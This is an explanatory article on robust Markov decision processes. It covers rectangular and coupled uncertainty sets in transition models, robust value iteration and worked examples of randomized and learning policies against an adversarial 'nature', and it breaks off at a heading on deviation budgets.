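# Robust Markov decision processes with coupled uncertainty in transition models

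## Markov decision processes, model error and worst-case planning

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Operations researchers developed the model in the late 1940s and 1950s, often to solve inventory problems. It is now also used in medicine, finance, ecology and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error.

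The transition probabilities in an MDP usually have to be estimated from limited data. A robust MDP replaces the estimated table of probabilities with a set of plausible tables, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. Most of the theory assumes that the errors in one state's probabilities don't restrict the errors in another's. Under coupled uncertainty the errors are related, typically because one unknown quantity, such as the demand for a product or the potency of a drug, affects the transitions in many states.

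### The model and its solution

An MDP has a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the full table P of these probabilities is the transition model. Each move yields a reward r(s, a, s′). A reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

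A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent policy, may use every state and action observed so far and may also choose its action at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in that state, and randomized if it draws from a fixed distribution over actions. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) remarks that a randomized policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is awkward to explain when the actions are medical treatments.

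The quantity to maximize is the expected discounted reward,

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy and rₜ the reward at step t. Write v(s) for the best expected discounted reward from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

with the sum running over next states s′. A state is worth whatever the best action there yields at once, plus the discounted worth of the place it leads to.

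Value iteration solves the equation by starting from a guess for the values and repeatedly substituting the current guess into the right-hand side to get a better one. This works because the right-hand side is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their updates differ by at most γd, since averaging and maximizing cannot enlarge a difference and multiplying by γ shrinks it. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the iteration converges to it from any starting guess. Taking an action that attains the maximum in each state, under the solution's values, gives a stationary deterministic policy that no history-dependent policy can beat. This policy is also uniformly optimal, meaning optimal for every distribution of starting states.

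The only parts of the policy and transition model that affect the updated value of state s are the action taken in s and the transitions out of s. The planner can therefore choose the action for each state separately. The difficulty of robust planning depends on whether errors in the model can be separated by state in a similar way.

### Errors in the estimated model

A straightforward way to plan from data is to count how often each transition occurred, treat the frequencies as the true transition probabilities, and solve the resulting MDP. These frequencies form the nominal model, the single best estimate, but even a good nominal model can mislead.

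Errors in estimated transition probabilities can bias the computed value of a fixed policy, even when the errors average to zero. For a stationary policy, the vector of values equals (I − γL)⁻¹ρ, where γ is the discount factor, L is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under that policy, and ρ is the vector of expected one-step rewards. The inverse makes the value a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so errors that cancel on average in the probabilities do not cancel in the value. Consider a machine that yields a reward of 1 in each period while it runs, keeps running with probability q, and yields nothing once broken. Its value is 1/(1 − γq), which is 6.9 when γ = 0.95 and the true q is 0.9. Suppose the data yield an estimate of either 0.8 or 1.0, with equal chance. The estimate is right on average, but the values computed from it are 4.2 and 20, which average 12.1.

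Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates*, derived closed-form approximations for the bias and variance that an empirical model introduces into value estimates for finite discounted MDPs in general. An analyst can use these approximations to put a confidence interval around a computed value. They validated the formulas on a large database of transactions and mailings from a mail-order catalogue firm. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, cite this work for the claim that expected reward can fall significantly after a small change in the parameters, and they report the same effect for nominal policies in their own numerical examples.

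The second reason is that a planner selects the action that looks best, and an action can look best because its estimate errs upwards. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance. The higher estimate is then +1 in three cases out of four, and averages 0.5. In an MDP the error also spreads, because the Bellman equation passes the inflated value back to every state from which the system can reach the overrated one.

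### Planning against a set of models

The robust approach replaces the nominal model with an uncertainty set U, the set of transition models against which the policy must hold up. The planner solves

maximize over π the minimum over P in U of R(π, P).

The inner minimum is the worst-case value of π. Researchers usually describe the problem as a game in which the planner announces a policy, and then nature, an imagined opponent, picks the model in U that gives this policy the lowest expected return and keeps it for the whole run. The game is a way to compute a lower bound and doesn't assume that the world is hostile. If the true model lies in U, the policy's expected return is at least its worst-case value.

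J. K. Satia and Roy Lave studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, but the subject became an active field only in the mid-2000s, after work on the shape of the uncertainty set. For an arbitrary set, even computing the worst-case value of a single policy can be intractable, so the useful theory began with sets of a special form.

Garud Iyengar, and in a separate paper Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out the simplest form in 2005. In a state-action-rectangular set (sa-rectangular in the literature), every pair of state and action has its own set Uₛₐ of possible next-state distributions, and U contains every combination:

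U = product over all pairs (s, a) of Uₛₐ.

Nature's choice for one state-action pair does not restrict its choice for another. Such uncertainty sets are called rectangular because the horizontal and vertical coordinates of points in a rectangle also vary independently, each over an interval. A typical Uₛₐ contains all distributions within some distance of the nominal one. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) lists the common distances, including the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of dissimilarity from information theory.

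The second form is looser. A state-rectangular set (s-rectangular in the literature) is a product over states only,

U = product over all states s of Uₛ,

where each member of Uₛ specifies the next-state distributions of all the actions in s together. Nature still treats the states independently, but within a state the actions may share a constraint. If two treatments for the same condition both depend on an unknown tolerance, say, a state-rectangular set can rule out the case in which the patient tolerates neither. Every state-action-rectangular set is also state-rectangular, and the reverse fails.

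Goyal and Grand-Clement trace this second form to a 2003 paper by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, while Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille credit Yann Le Tallec's 2007 thesis and a 2013 paper by Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem. In the 2013 paper, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem studied state-rectangular sets extensively and proved that an optimal policy can be stationary but may have to be randomized.

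### Robust value iteration

For a state-action-rectangular set the Bellman equation needs one change. Nature now picks the distribution p after each action, so the robust Bellman equation reads

v(s) = max over a of min over p in Uₛₐ of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

Its solution gives the best worst-case value from every state. Robust value iteration finds it as follows.

1. Start with any table of values, for instance zero everywhere.
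2. For each state and action, hold the current values fixed and find the distribution in Uₛₐ with the lowest expected reward-plus-continuation. This is nature's move.
3. In each state, take the action for which that lowest figure is highest, and record the figure as the state's new value.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the values barely change, then read off the policy from the maximizing actions.

Only step 2 is new, and for many uncertainty sets it takes little computation. Suppose an action can lead to three next states with current values 10, 5 and 0, and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring the immediate reward and the discount, the nominal expectation is 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5. Now suppose the true distribution can be any within L1 distance 0.2 of the nominal one. The distance counts both the decrease in one state's probability and the matching increase in another's, so at most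 0.1 can move in total. The worst case moves 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, which gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and an expectation of 4 + 1.5 + 0 = 5.5.

The same greedy method solves the step for any L1 radius. Nature takes probability from the most valuable next state until none is left, then from the second most valuable, and moves it all to the least valuable. With a radius of 1.2, it could move 0.6 of the probability, emptying the top state and taking 0.1 from the middle one, and the expected value would drop to 1. The worst-case probabilities depend on the ranking of the next states, which may change between rounds as the values converge, so one cannot compute a single pessimistic table of probabilities at the outset and use it in an ordinary MDP.

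The contraction argument still holds after this change, because taking a minimum cannot enlarge a difference between two value tables either. The error therefore shrinks by at least the factor γ in each round. Grand-Clément's rule is to stop once no state's value changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in a round, which guarantees that the values are within ε of the solution. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.01 and a first-round change of 1, his bound guarantees that this happens by round 153. The guarantee for the policy is weaker, because a policy derived from values with error ε may fall short of the optimum by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 0.38 in this example.

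For a state-rectangular set, steps 2 and 3 merge. Nature's choice in a state now affects several actions together, so the planner can no longer price each action separately and pick the best. The equation becomes

v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P(s) in Uₛ of Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

with the sum over actions and next states, and π(s) a probability distribution over actions. Every round requires the solution of a small zero-sum game in each state. That costs more than sorting a list, but when Uₛ is convex, standard methods for such games handle it, and faster special-purpose ones exist for the common distances.

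### Nature's own decision process

For a fixed stationary policy π, nature can find the transition model that is worst over an infinite run by minimizing state by state, because its problem is itself an MDP. The states are those of the original problem, and nature's actions in state s are the members of Uₛ. If nature picks P(s), the system moves to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), and nature receives the negative of the planner's expected reward. Grand-Clément calls this the adversarial MDP. It is an ordinary MDP except that nature may have infinitely many actions.

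A stationary deterministic policy for nature picks one member of Uₛ in each state s. When U is state-rectangular, these policies correspond exactly to the transition models in U, so the theory of ordinary MDPs applies directly. Some model in U is worst for π from every starting state, and value iteration or any other standard method finds it. If each Uₛ is a polytope (a region with flat sides and finitely many corners), the search can be limited to the corners.

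This argument depends on independence between states. An ordinary planner can choose an action in one state without giving up any option in another, and the product form lets nature choose transitions with the same freedom. If instead the harshest transitions in state 1 exclude the harshest in state 2, minimizing in each state separately produces a combination of transition probabilities that no model in U contains.

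The robust Bellman equation still has a unique solution when the uncertainty is coupled, since the contraction argument doesn't require independence. But *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that for a general set, this solution is no longer the true worst-case value. It is the worst-case value over a larger set in which nature may combine transitions freely. Conversely, Grand-Clément proves that if the equation gives the correct optimum on a compact convex set for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors, then the set is state-rectangular. If such a set is coupled, the equation may still give the correct optimum for particular rewards, but not in general.

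### When the best policy has to randomize

Randomization never helps the planner in an ordinary MDP. It does not help against a state-action-rectangular set either, because nature can choose the worst response to each action without knowing how often the planner will use it. Randomization can help against a state-rectangular set, and an example in Grand-Clément's notes shows by how much.

There are two states, and the discount factor is 1/2. The second state is absorbing and gives a reward of 1 in every period, so its value is 2. In the first state, the planner tries to reach the second by choosing action a₁, which succeeds with probability p, or action a₂, which succeeds with probability 1 − p. A failed attempt gives no reward and leaves the system in the first state. A successful attempt gives an immediate reward of 1 under a₂ and none under a₁, so including the discounted value of the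 second state, it is worth 2 under a₂ and 1 under a₁. Nature chooses p between 0 and 1. The uncertainty set is state-rectangular because only one state has uncertain transitions, but it is not state-action-rectangular because the two actions share p.

Both deterministic policies have a worst-case value of 0. If the planner always plays a₁, nature sets p = 0 and the system never crosses. If the planner always plays a₂, nature sets p = 1, with the same result.

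Now let the planner play a₁ with probability x at every attempt. The value of the first state is

v = 2 [ xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p) ] / [ 1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) ].

For fixed x, this is a ratio of two linear functions of p, so it is monotone in p and nature's best choice is an endpoint. The value is 2x/(1 + x) at p = 1, which increases with x, and 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) at p = 0, which decreases with x. The planner therefore does best where the two curves cross. Setting them equal gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732 and the worst-case value is about 0.845. The planner plays the less rewarding action about 73% of the time because playing a₂ more often would let nature do more harm by blocking it.

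Robust value iteration converges quickly to the same figure but never reaches it exactly. With the second state held at its known value of 2 and the first started at 0, successive rounds give 0.667, 0.810, 0.838 and 0.844. An exact answer is awkward to store because the optimal probability is irrational, even though every number in the problem is rational. Ordinary MDPs with rational data always have a rational solution, because linear programming solves them.

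Nature's optimal choice is p = √3 − 1, and against that model the planner gets 0.845 from a₁, a₂ or any mixture of the two. The coin toss therefore gains nothing against this model. It improves the worst case by removing nature's incentive to choose a different one. Nature must commit to p before the coin is tossed, and no value of p holds both actions below 0.845.

Grand-Clément shows that the number of actions an optimal policy needs to mix in each state is at most the dimension of Uₛ plus one, where the dimension counts the independent ways the model can err in that state. In the example, the uncertainty has one dimension and the policy mixes two actions.

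The general theorem covers every state-rectangular set that is convex and compact (closed and bounded, so that the minimum exists). For such a set there is a stationary policy, possibly randomized, that is uniformly optimal, and no history-dependent policy has a higher worst-case value. The solution of the robust Bellman equation identifies this policy. The planner would also get the same value if nature had to announce its model first. The usual minimax theorems don't apply directly to R(π, P), because they require a payoff that is concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's. R(π, P) is neither, since it multiplies probabilities from different steps together. Within a single state, with the continuation values held fixed, the payoff is linear in each player's choice, so a minimax theorem does apply. Independence between states then allows the proof to combine these one-state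 results into a result for the whole process.

If a state-rectangular set is not convex, there may be no optimal stationary policy. Consider a system that alternates between a base state and one of two others, a good state that gives a reward of 1 and a bad state that gives none. The base state has two actions, and there are two possible models. In one, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad state; in the other, the reverse holds. The best stationary policy chooses by a fair coin toss at every visit to the base, for a worst-case value of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A history-dependent planner can toss the coin only on the first visit, learn from the outcome which action leads to the good state, and take that action from then on, for a value of 4.29. Adding all mixtures of the two models makes the set convex and removes this advantage, because nature can then choose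 the even mixture, in which each action leads to the good state half the time and there is nothing to learn. For state-action-rectangular sets, compactness alone guarantees that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal.

These results hold for discounted rewards, but Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille found that some of them fail when the objective is the long-run average reward. With state-action-rectangular sets, there is still a stationary deterministic optimal policy, but with state-rectangular sets an optimal policy may not exist. They see this as a reason to use the more restrictive state-action-rectangular sets in practice. The argument is somewhat persuasive when the planner has no natural discount factor, but it does not address whether errors really are independent across actions.

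### Every state at its worst

The crossing example also shows that assuming independence can weaken a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the analyst, for convenience, drops the link between the two actions and lets nature pick each success probability separately. The new set is the rectangular extension of the old one, which is the smallest state-action-rectangular set that contains it. Nature can now block both actions at once, so every policy, randomized or not, has a worst-case value of 0. The guarantee of 0.845 is lost, although the analyst's knowledge of the system has not changed.

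Transition errors can also be linked between states, but state-rectangular theory assumes that they are not. An uncertainty set is coupled (non-rectangular in the literature) if the transitions of one state restrict those possible in another. A planner who applies the robust Bellman equation to a coupled set in effect plans for its rectangular extension. The resulting value is a valid lower bound on the policy's worst-case value, because the extension contains every model in the coupled set. But the bound may be far below what the policy would earn in the worst plausible model, and the policy may be the wrong one, chosen to withstand combinations of errors that the data exclude.

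The main objection to rectangular uncertainty sets is that they treat the uncertainty in each state as independent, so every state can take its worst transitions at once. Goyal and Grand-Clement make this objection most strongly for the case in which common underlying factors drive the transitions in many states. The worst case may then combine transitions that no value of those factors would produce together.

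Li, Hu and colleagues describe an application that illustrates this point, though they use it to motivate a state-rectangular set. A firm manages stock along a supply chain and pays for storage and unmet orders. The state records the stock on hand and the orders in transit, and a single demand rate, whose true level is unknown, drives the changes in stock. The analyst considers a few candidate rates, such as low, normal and peak. With independence between states, the worst case can combine peak demand whenever the shelves are nearly empty with the lowest demand whenever they are full, which no single demand rate could produce. The firm then pays for unmet orders in the first case and idle stock in the second.

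## Whether the true model is fixed or can change over time

Links between states make the worst case milder only if nature's choices must satisfy them over the whole run. In the supply-chain example, if nature can choose a new demand rate every week, it can pick the peak rate when stock is low and the low rate when stock is high. Each week's choice belongs to the uncertainty set, but the firm still faces the combination that coupling was meant to exclude.

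*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) defines uncertainty as static if nature chooses the transition model once, and dynamic if it may choose again at each visit to a state. For convex, compact state-rectangular uncertainty sets and discounted rewards, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the planner's best guarantee is the same against a fixed model as against a nature that reacts to the whole history, including its own past choices. For coupled sets, these two guarantees can differ greatly.

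### What nature sees before it chooses

If nature can pick a new model from U in every period and remembers all earlier states and actions, the harm it can do depends on what else it sees before it picks. Grand-Clément analyzes three possible orders of play.

Nature is strongest when it picks the distribution of the next state after seeing both the current state s and the planner's action a. It can pick any distribution that some model in U has in its entry for (s, a). Because nature doesn't have to commit to the other entries, it can use a different model at each step, and the links between entries have no effect. A coupled set and its state-action-rectangular extension therefore give nature the same options. If U is compact, the worst case of a stationary policy equals its worst case over fixed models in the extension. The stationary policy that is uniformly optimal for the extension is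 also uniformly optimal here.

If nature sees the state s but moves before the planner acts, it must choose next-state distributions for all the actions in s together. Links between actions in the same state then constrain nature, but links between states still don't. The coupled set U is equivalent to its state-rectangular extension, and some stationary policy is again optimal. The proof uses the robust Bellman equation, which is the same for both sets. Under the policy that solves this equation, the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at least v(s) in every period, whatever nature picks. Summing over the periods shows that the policy's expected total discounted reward from a starting state s is at least v(s).

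Memory doesn't help against either kind of nature, because past transitions can't be used to predict nature's next choice. In the earlier example with a base state and two possible models, memory raised the guarantee to 4.29 against a fixed model. If nature can switch models between visits, the planner has to toss a fair coin on every visit, and the guarantee drops to 2.37, the same as for the stationary policy.

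### When nature moves before seeing the state

In the remaining order of play, nature has to pick a complete model from U before it sees the current state. Coupling then constrains nature somewhat within each period, because nature doesn't know which row of the table the system will use. If U is state-rectangular, picking before seeing the state makes no difference, because nature can choose the worst row for every state in advance.

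Nature does know the previous state and action and the model it used then, so it knows the probability b(s) of each current state. This resembles a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a decision maker has incomplete information about the state and acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states. For a fixed stationary policy π, nature's problem has its own Bellman equation,

w(b) = min over P in U of Σ b(s) π(a | s) [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) r(s, a, s′) + γ w(P(· | s, a)) ],

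where the outer sum runs over states and actions and the inner one over next states. At the end of the period nature learns s and a, so its next belief is the row P(· | s, a). The right-hand side is a contraction, and its unique solution gives the worst-case value of π. Nature's best choice depends only on its belief, but there are infinitely many beliefs, so a finite table of values no longer suffices.

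The protection coupling gives here depends on how well nature can predict the state. Consider a system with two states, no choice of action, and a reward of 1 whenever the system stays where it is. One model always sends the system to the first state, the other always sends it to the second, and U contains all mixtures of the two. If nature must keep one mixture throughout, its worst choice still leaves the system in place about half the time, and the value from the first state at γ = 0.9 is about 4.99. If nature can alternate between the two models, the system moves in every period and the value is 0, the same as under the rectangular extension. Nature does not need to observe the state to do this, because the transitions it picks are deterministic and it can work out where the system is.

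The planner may also need to base its actions on the current period. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the system starts in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and γ = 1/2. The only reward, 1, comes from moving from state 0 to an absorbing good state. Action a₁ makes that move under model 1, and a₂ makes it under model 2; the wrong action ends the run with no reward. From state 1, the run also ends with no reward under model 1, but under model 2 the system moves to state 0, where the planner can act in the next period.

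By the second period nature knows the state, and the planner can do no better than flip a fair coin. In the first period nature can't tell the two states apart. If it picks model 2, a run that started in state 1 gets a second chance, which is worth 1/8 to the planner on average. The planner should therefore guard more against model 1 by playing a₁ with probability 5/8, which guarantees 5/16. A stationary policy has to use the same probability in both periods, so its best choice is 3/5, which guarantees 3/10.

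### Learning a fixed model

If nature picks one model from a coupled set and keeps it, a transition out of one state is evidence about the transition probabilities of other states, and a planner with memory can use that evidence. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the planner's task to a bandit problem, in which one learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward.

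Grand-Clément gives an example in which a single observation is enough to beat every stationary policy. There are two states, s₀ and s₁, and the system starts in s₀. Whatever the current state and action, the next state is s₀ with the same unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Action a₁ yields 0 if the system stays in its current state and −1 if it moves. Action a₂ yields 1 if the system moves and −1 if it stays.

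The best stationary policy plays a₁ with probability 2/3 in both states. In s₀, its expected reward is

−(2/3)(1 − p) + (1/3)(1 − 2p) = −1/3,

and p cancels in the same way in s₁. The policy therefore earns −1/3 per period whatever nature does, for a total of −1/(3(1 − γ)). No stationary policy guarantees more. If the planner plays a₁ in s₀ less than two-thirds of the time, nature sets p = 1, the system never leaves s₀, and every period yields less than −1/3. If the planner plays it more often, nature sets p = 1/3. A period in s₁ then yields −1/3 under either action, and a period in s₀ yields less. At exactly two-thirds, p = 1 still holds the planner to −1/3.

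A planner with memory can do the following.

1. In periods 0 and 1, play a₁ with probability 2/3, as the stationary policy does.
2. Note the state in period 1, the result of the first transition.
3. If it was s₀, bet from then on that the next state will always be s₀, by playing a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁. If it was s₁, bet on s₁ in the same way.

A bet on s₀ has an expected reward of −(1 − p)² per period, and a bet on s₁ has −p². The planner bets on s₀ with probability p, so the average is −p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals −1/4. The guarantee is therefore

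−1/3 − γ/3 − γ²/(4(1 − γ)),

which is higher than the stationary one for every γ above 0. At γ = 0.9, the learning policy guarantees about −2.66 and the best stationary policy about −3.33.

The gain comes entirely from the coupling. To hold a planner to −1/3 in every period, nature needs p = 2/3 in s₀ and p = 1/3 in s₁, the values at which both actions yield −1/3. The state-rectangular extension allows that combination, but the coupled set doesn't. In this example, however, modeling the coupling doesn't help a planner who insists on a stationary policy, since the best guarantee such a policy achieves under the coupled set is −3.33, the same as the best guarantee under the extension.

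The gain also depends on p staying fixed over time. The table gives the worst-case values of the two policies at γ = 0.9 under different assumptions about p.

| What nature can do | Play a₁ two-thirds of the time | Learn from one transition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one p for the whole run | −3.33 | −2.66 |
| Choose p again after seeing the state | −3.33 | −8.73 |
| Choose p again after seeing the state and action | −10 | −10 |

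If p can change, the learning policy does poorly. Its bets are predictable after the first transition, so nature can send the system to the other state every time, even without seeing the current state, and the planner loses 1 per period. The stationary policy performs the same for every p and loses nothing unless nature can see its action first. A planner who wrongly assumes that the model is fixed may therefore do much worse than one who never tried to learn.

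### Long-run average reward

A single transition gives little evidence about p, and a planner who keeps estimating p can do better. The size of the improvement is easiest to see when the objective is the long-run average reward, because reward lost during a finite learning phase does not affect that average. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study this case for uncertainty sets of any shape, assuming that nature commits to one model at the start.

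Their main assumption is that every model in U is weakly communicating. This means that there is a group of states within which the planner can get from any state to any other under some policy, and that the system eventually leaves every state outside the group for good. The planner can therefore recover from any mistake. The regret of a policy after T periods is Tα(P) minus the reward it has collected, where α(P) is the best long-run average reward a planner could earn knowing that the model is P.

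If a policy's expected regret grows more slowly than T under every model in U, its regret per period tends to zero. Its average reward therefore converges to the optimal average reward α(P), whichever model P in U is the true one, and its worst case is the infimum of α(P) over U. No policy can guarantee more, because the true model may have an α(P) equal to or arbitrarily near that infimum. A learning algorithm with sublinear regret is therefore robust-optimal, and the argument requires neither rectangularity nor a robust Bellman equation.

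Such algorithms exist for weakly communicating models, but most of their regret bounds hold with high probability, not in expectation. Wang and Si obtain bounds in expectation by running an algorithm in epochs of doubling length and discarding all data at the end of each. They apply this method to Zhang and Xie's UCB-AVG, whose regret grows roughly as √T.

The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, so the two-state example fits it once the state includes the last transition. When p is known, the best average reward is lowest at p = 1/3 and p = 2/3, where it is −1/9. A planner who never stops learning can therefore guarantee a long-run average of −1/9, compared with −1/4 after a single observation and −1/3 for the best stationary policy.

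Weak communication is a substantial restriction, and Wang and Si give a counterexample in which it fails. From the initial state, one action leads to an absorbing state that yields 1 in every period, and the other leads to an absorbing state that yields nothing. Nature chooses which action leads to which state. A planner who knew the model would average 1 per period, but a planner who doesn't know it gets only one try, and under one of the two models the regret per period is at least 1/2. Many of the decisions for which people want worst-case guarantees are also irreversible, such as choosing a treatment when the wrong one could kill the patient.

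A policy can also be optimal in the long-run average while its total loss grows without limit. Suppose one action always yields 1 and another always yields 0. A policy that takes the second action about √T times in the first T periods still averages 1 in the long run, but it loses about √T in total reward. Wang and Si therefore define the transient value of a policy as its total expected reward over T periods minus Tα*, in the limit of large T and under the least favourable model, where α* is the best guaranteed average. The transient value can't exceed the span of the relative values under a worst model, which is roughly the advantage of starting in the best state over starting in the worst. It has no lower limit, even for optimal policies. For typical learning algorithms, the shortfall can grow like √T because they never stop exploring.

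Only the regret under the worst model matters for the transient value, because under any model with a higher α(P), the surplus over α* grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds a sublinear regret. Wang and Si use this to build a policy whose shortfall stays bounded. The policy follows the optimal stationary policy for the worst model while statistically testing whether the observed transitions fit that model. If the test rejects that model, the policy switches to a learning algorithm until the end of the current epoch.

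False alarms are the main danger because they start exploration that isn't needed and can lose reward. With one choice of the tuning parameter, epoch j lasts 2ʲ periods and the chance of a false alarm in it is at most 4⁻ʲ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a false alarm loses at most 2ʲ in reward, and the expected losses over all epochs add up to at most 1. Even with such a strict test, the expected delay in detecting a different model grows only in proportion to j, while the epochs double in length. The transient value is then at least −1 minus 4/3 of the span of the relative values. This result requires a unique worst model, and either that every other model can be told apart from it under the stationary policy or that this policy keeps visiting every state under the worst model.

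### Which assumption suits which problem

A fixed model is the natural assumption when the unknown is a physical constant. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, give the example of an aircraft controller that must work for a range of geometries and masses. The plane's mass may be uncertain, but it doesn't change with the manoeuvre. They argue that the model is fixed in most applications, although most algorithms for robust reinforcement learning guard against one that changes at every step. Their own method considers only stationary policies, for which the fixed and changing cases coincide on rectangular sets. On a coupled set, considering only stationary policies can lose all of the possible gain, as in the two-state example.

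An attacker who watches the system and adapts resembles the nature that sees the state, or the state and the action, so the rectangular extension is the right model and its conservatism is justified. A link between the transition probabilities of different states that held in past data, before anyone was trying to exploit the policy, does not limit the attacker unless something physically prevents them from breaking it.

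Weather is harder to classify. If each day's conditions are an independent draw from a stable but unknown climate, and the planner doesn't see the draw before acting, the problem is equivalent to one with a fixed model. The system uses only one row of the transition table per day, so only the average of that row over possible conditions affects the expected reward. Grand-Clément proves this equivalence for transition probabilities redrawn independently each period. If conditions persist for several days and the planner can observe them, they belong in the state. If the climate itself drifts, the nature that moves before seeing the state may be the closest of the three, since the weather doesn't depend on the system's state. This model is still pessimistic, because nature can use the history to choose the most damaging sequence. Deviation budgets, which limit how often or how far the model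 may depart from the nominal one, are a compromise.

Even where a fixed model is plausible, the best policy may be impractical to compute or store. Finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard in general, even when U contains only two models, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is unlikely to exist. To limit storage, a planner can stop using memory after enough periods and lose little, because discounting shrinks later rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards after the first 44 periods total less than 0.1 in absolute value. But even with two states and two actions, there are more than 10²⁶ possible 44-period histories, and a general policy needs an instruction for each.

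A short summary of the history is often enough. In the two-state example, the number of times each state has come up contains all the evidence about p. The resulting policy is still harder to check and explain than a stationary one, since two patients in the same condition may get different treatments because of what happened earlier. A stationary policy is a sensible choice if the run is too short for learning to help, or if the planner doubts that the model will stay fixed.

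## Limiting how many times the model can deviate

When nature can pick a new model at every step after seeing the state and the action, links between states give the planner no protection. A deviation budget restores some protection by limiting how many times nature can depart from the nominal model over the whole run, so a deviation in one place leaves fewer for others. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) brought this idea to robust MDPs. As in a state-rectangular set, each state s has nominal transition probabilities and rewards and a set Uₛ of alternatives, but at most D deviations from the nominal values can occur. The planner trusts the nominal model completely when D = 0, and the uncertainty becomes rectangular again once D is large enough to cover every state or step.

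A budget links states only if they share it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions* (Zhang, Steimle and Denton, 2015) also uses an "uncertainty budget", in a model of when to start drugs for type 2 diabetes. Each row of the transition matrix has its own budget, which limits the total movement of the probabilities in that row. All rows can use up their budgets at once, so the uncertainty set remains rectangular. Zhang and colleagues chose this form because it keeps the problem easy to solve.

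### Deviating states fixed in advance

In the first version of the model, nature chooses up to D states before the run starts, gives each of them new parameters from that state's set Uₛ, and leaves the rest at their nominal values. The choice holds for the whole run, and the planner never learns which states nature chose.

Mannor and colleagues proved that planning against such a set is NP-hard, even when every Uₛ is a line segment consisting of all mixtures of two alternatives. The result holds for history-dependent randomized policies and for simpler policies that use only the current state and the time.

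Nature's side of the problem is already hard. The proof relies on the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) uses a related construction that shows where the difficulty comes from. Every line and every point of the network has its own state, and under the nominal model all of them lead to a reward of 1. A deviation at a line's state diverts the system to one of the line's two endpoints, which does no harm unless a second deviation has removed the reward there. To remove the reward for every line with a limited number of deviations, nature needs a small set of points that touches them all. In general, the damage from a deviation in one state depends on which other states deviate, so nature can't rank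 the states and take the worst D.

If D is very small, a computer can try every combination of deviating states. With 1,000 states and D = 2, there are 499,500 pairs. Finding a good deterministic policy is still hard. Wu and colleagues, who count deviating state-action pairs, show that with a budget of two, it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy has a worst-case value above zero. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. For general budgets, they place the problem in a harder class than NP, so under standard assumptions it cannot be written as an integer program of reasonable size.

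The problem becomes much easier if only the rewards can deviate. The policy alone then determines how often the system visits each state, and the loss from a deviation in a state is the visit frequency times the drop in reward. Nature chooses the D deviations with the largest losses. The sum of these losses is a convex function of the visit frequencies, and the frequencies that a policy can produce satisfy linear constraints, so the planner's problem is convex. Mannor and colleagues show that it can be solved in polynomial time whenever one can efficiently minimize a linear function over each Uₛ. If the sets Uₛ are polytopes, the problem is a linear program.

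This method relies on randomized policies. Suppose two actions lead to different end states, each worth 1 unless its reward drops to 0, and only one reward can drop. Choosing either action with certainty guarantees only 0, while choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 1/2. Wu and colleagues give an example with these values and note that the ratio of the best randomized guarantee to the best deterministic one can be arbitrarily large.

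If the planner must use a deterministic policy, the problem is NP-hard even with two stages and one deviating reward. The system moves at random to one of several intermediate states, and the planner assigns each of these to an end state. Nature then cancels the reward at the end state that receives the most probability, so the planner has to spread the probability as evenly as possible. This amounts to dividing a list of numbers into groups with equal sums, a classic hard problem. Wu and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for this case that always achieves close to one fifth of the optimum, and it reached at least 91% in their tests.

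### A budget that nature spends during the run

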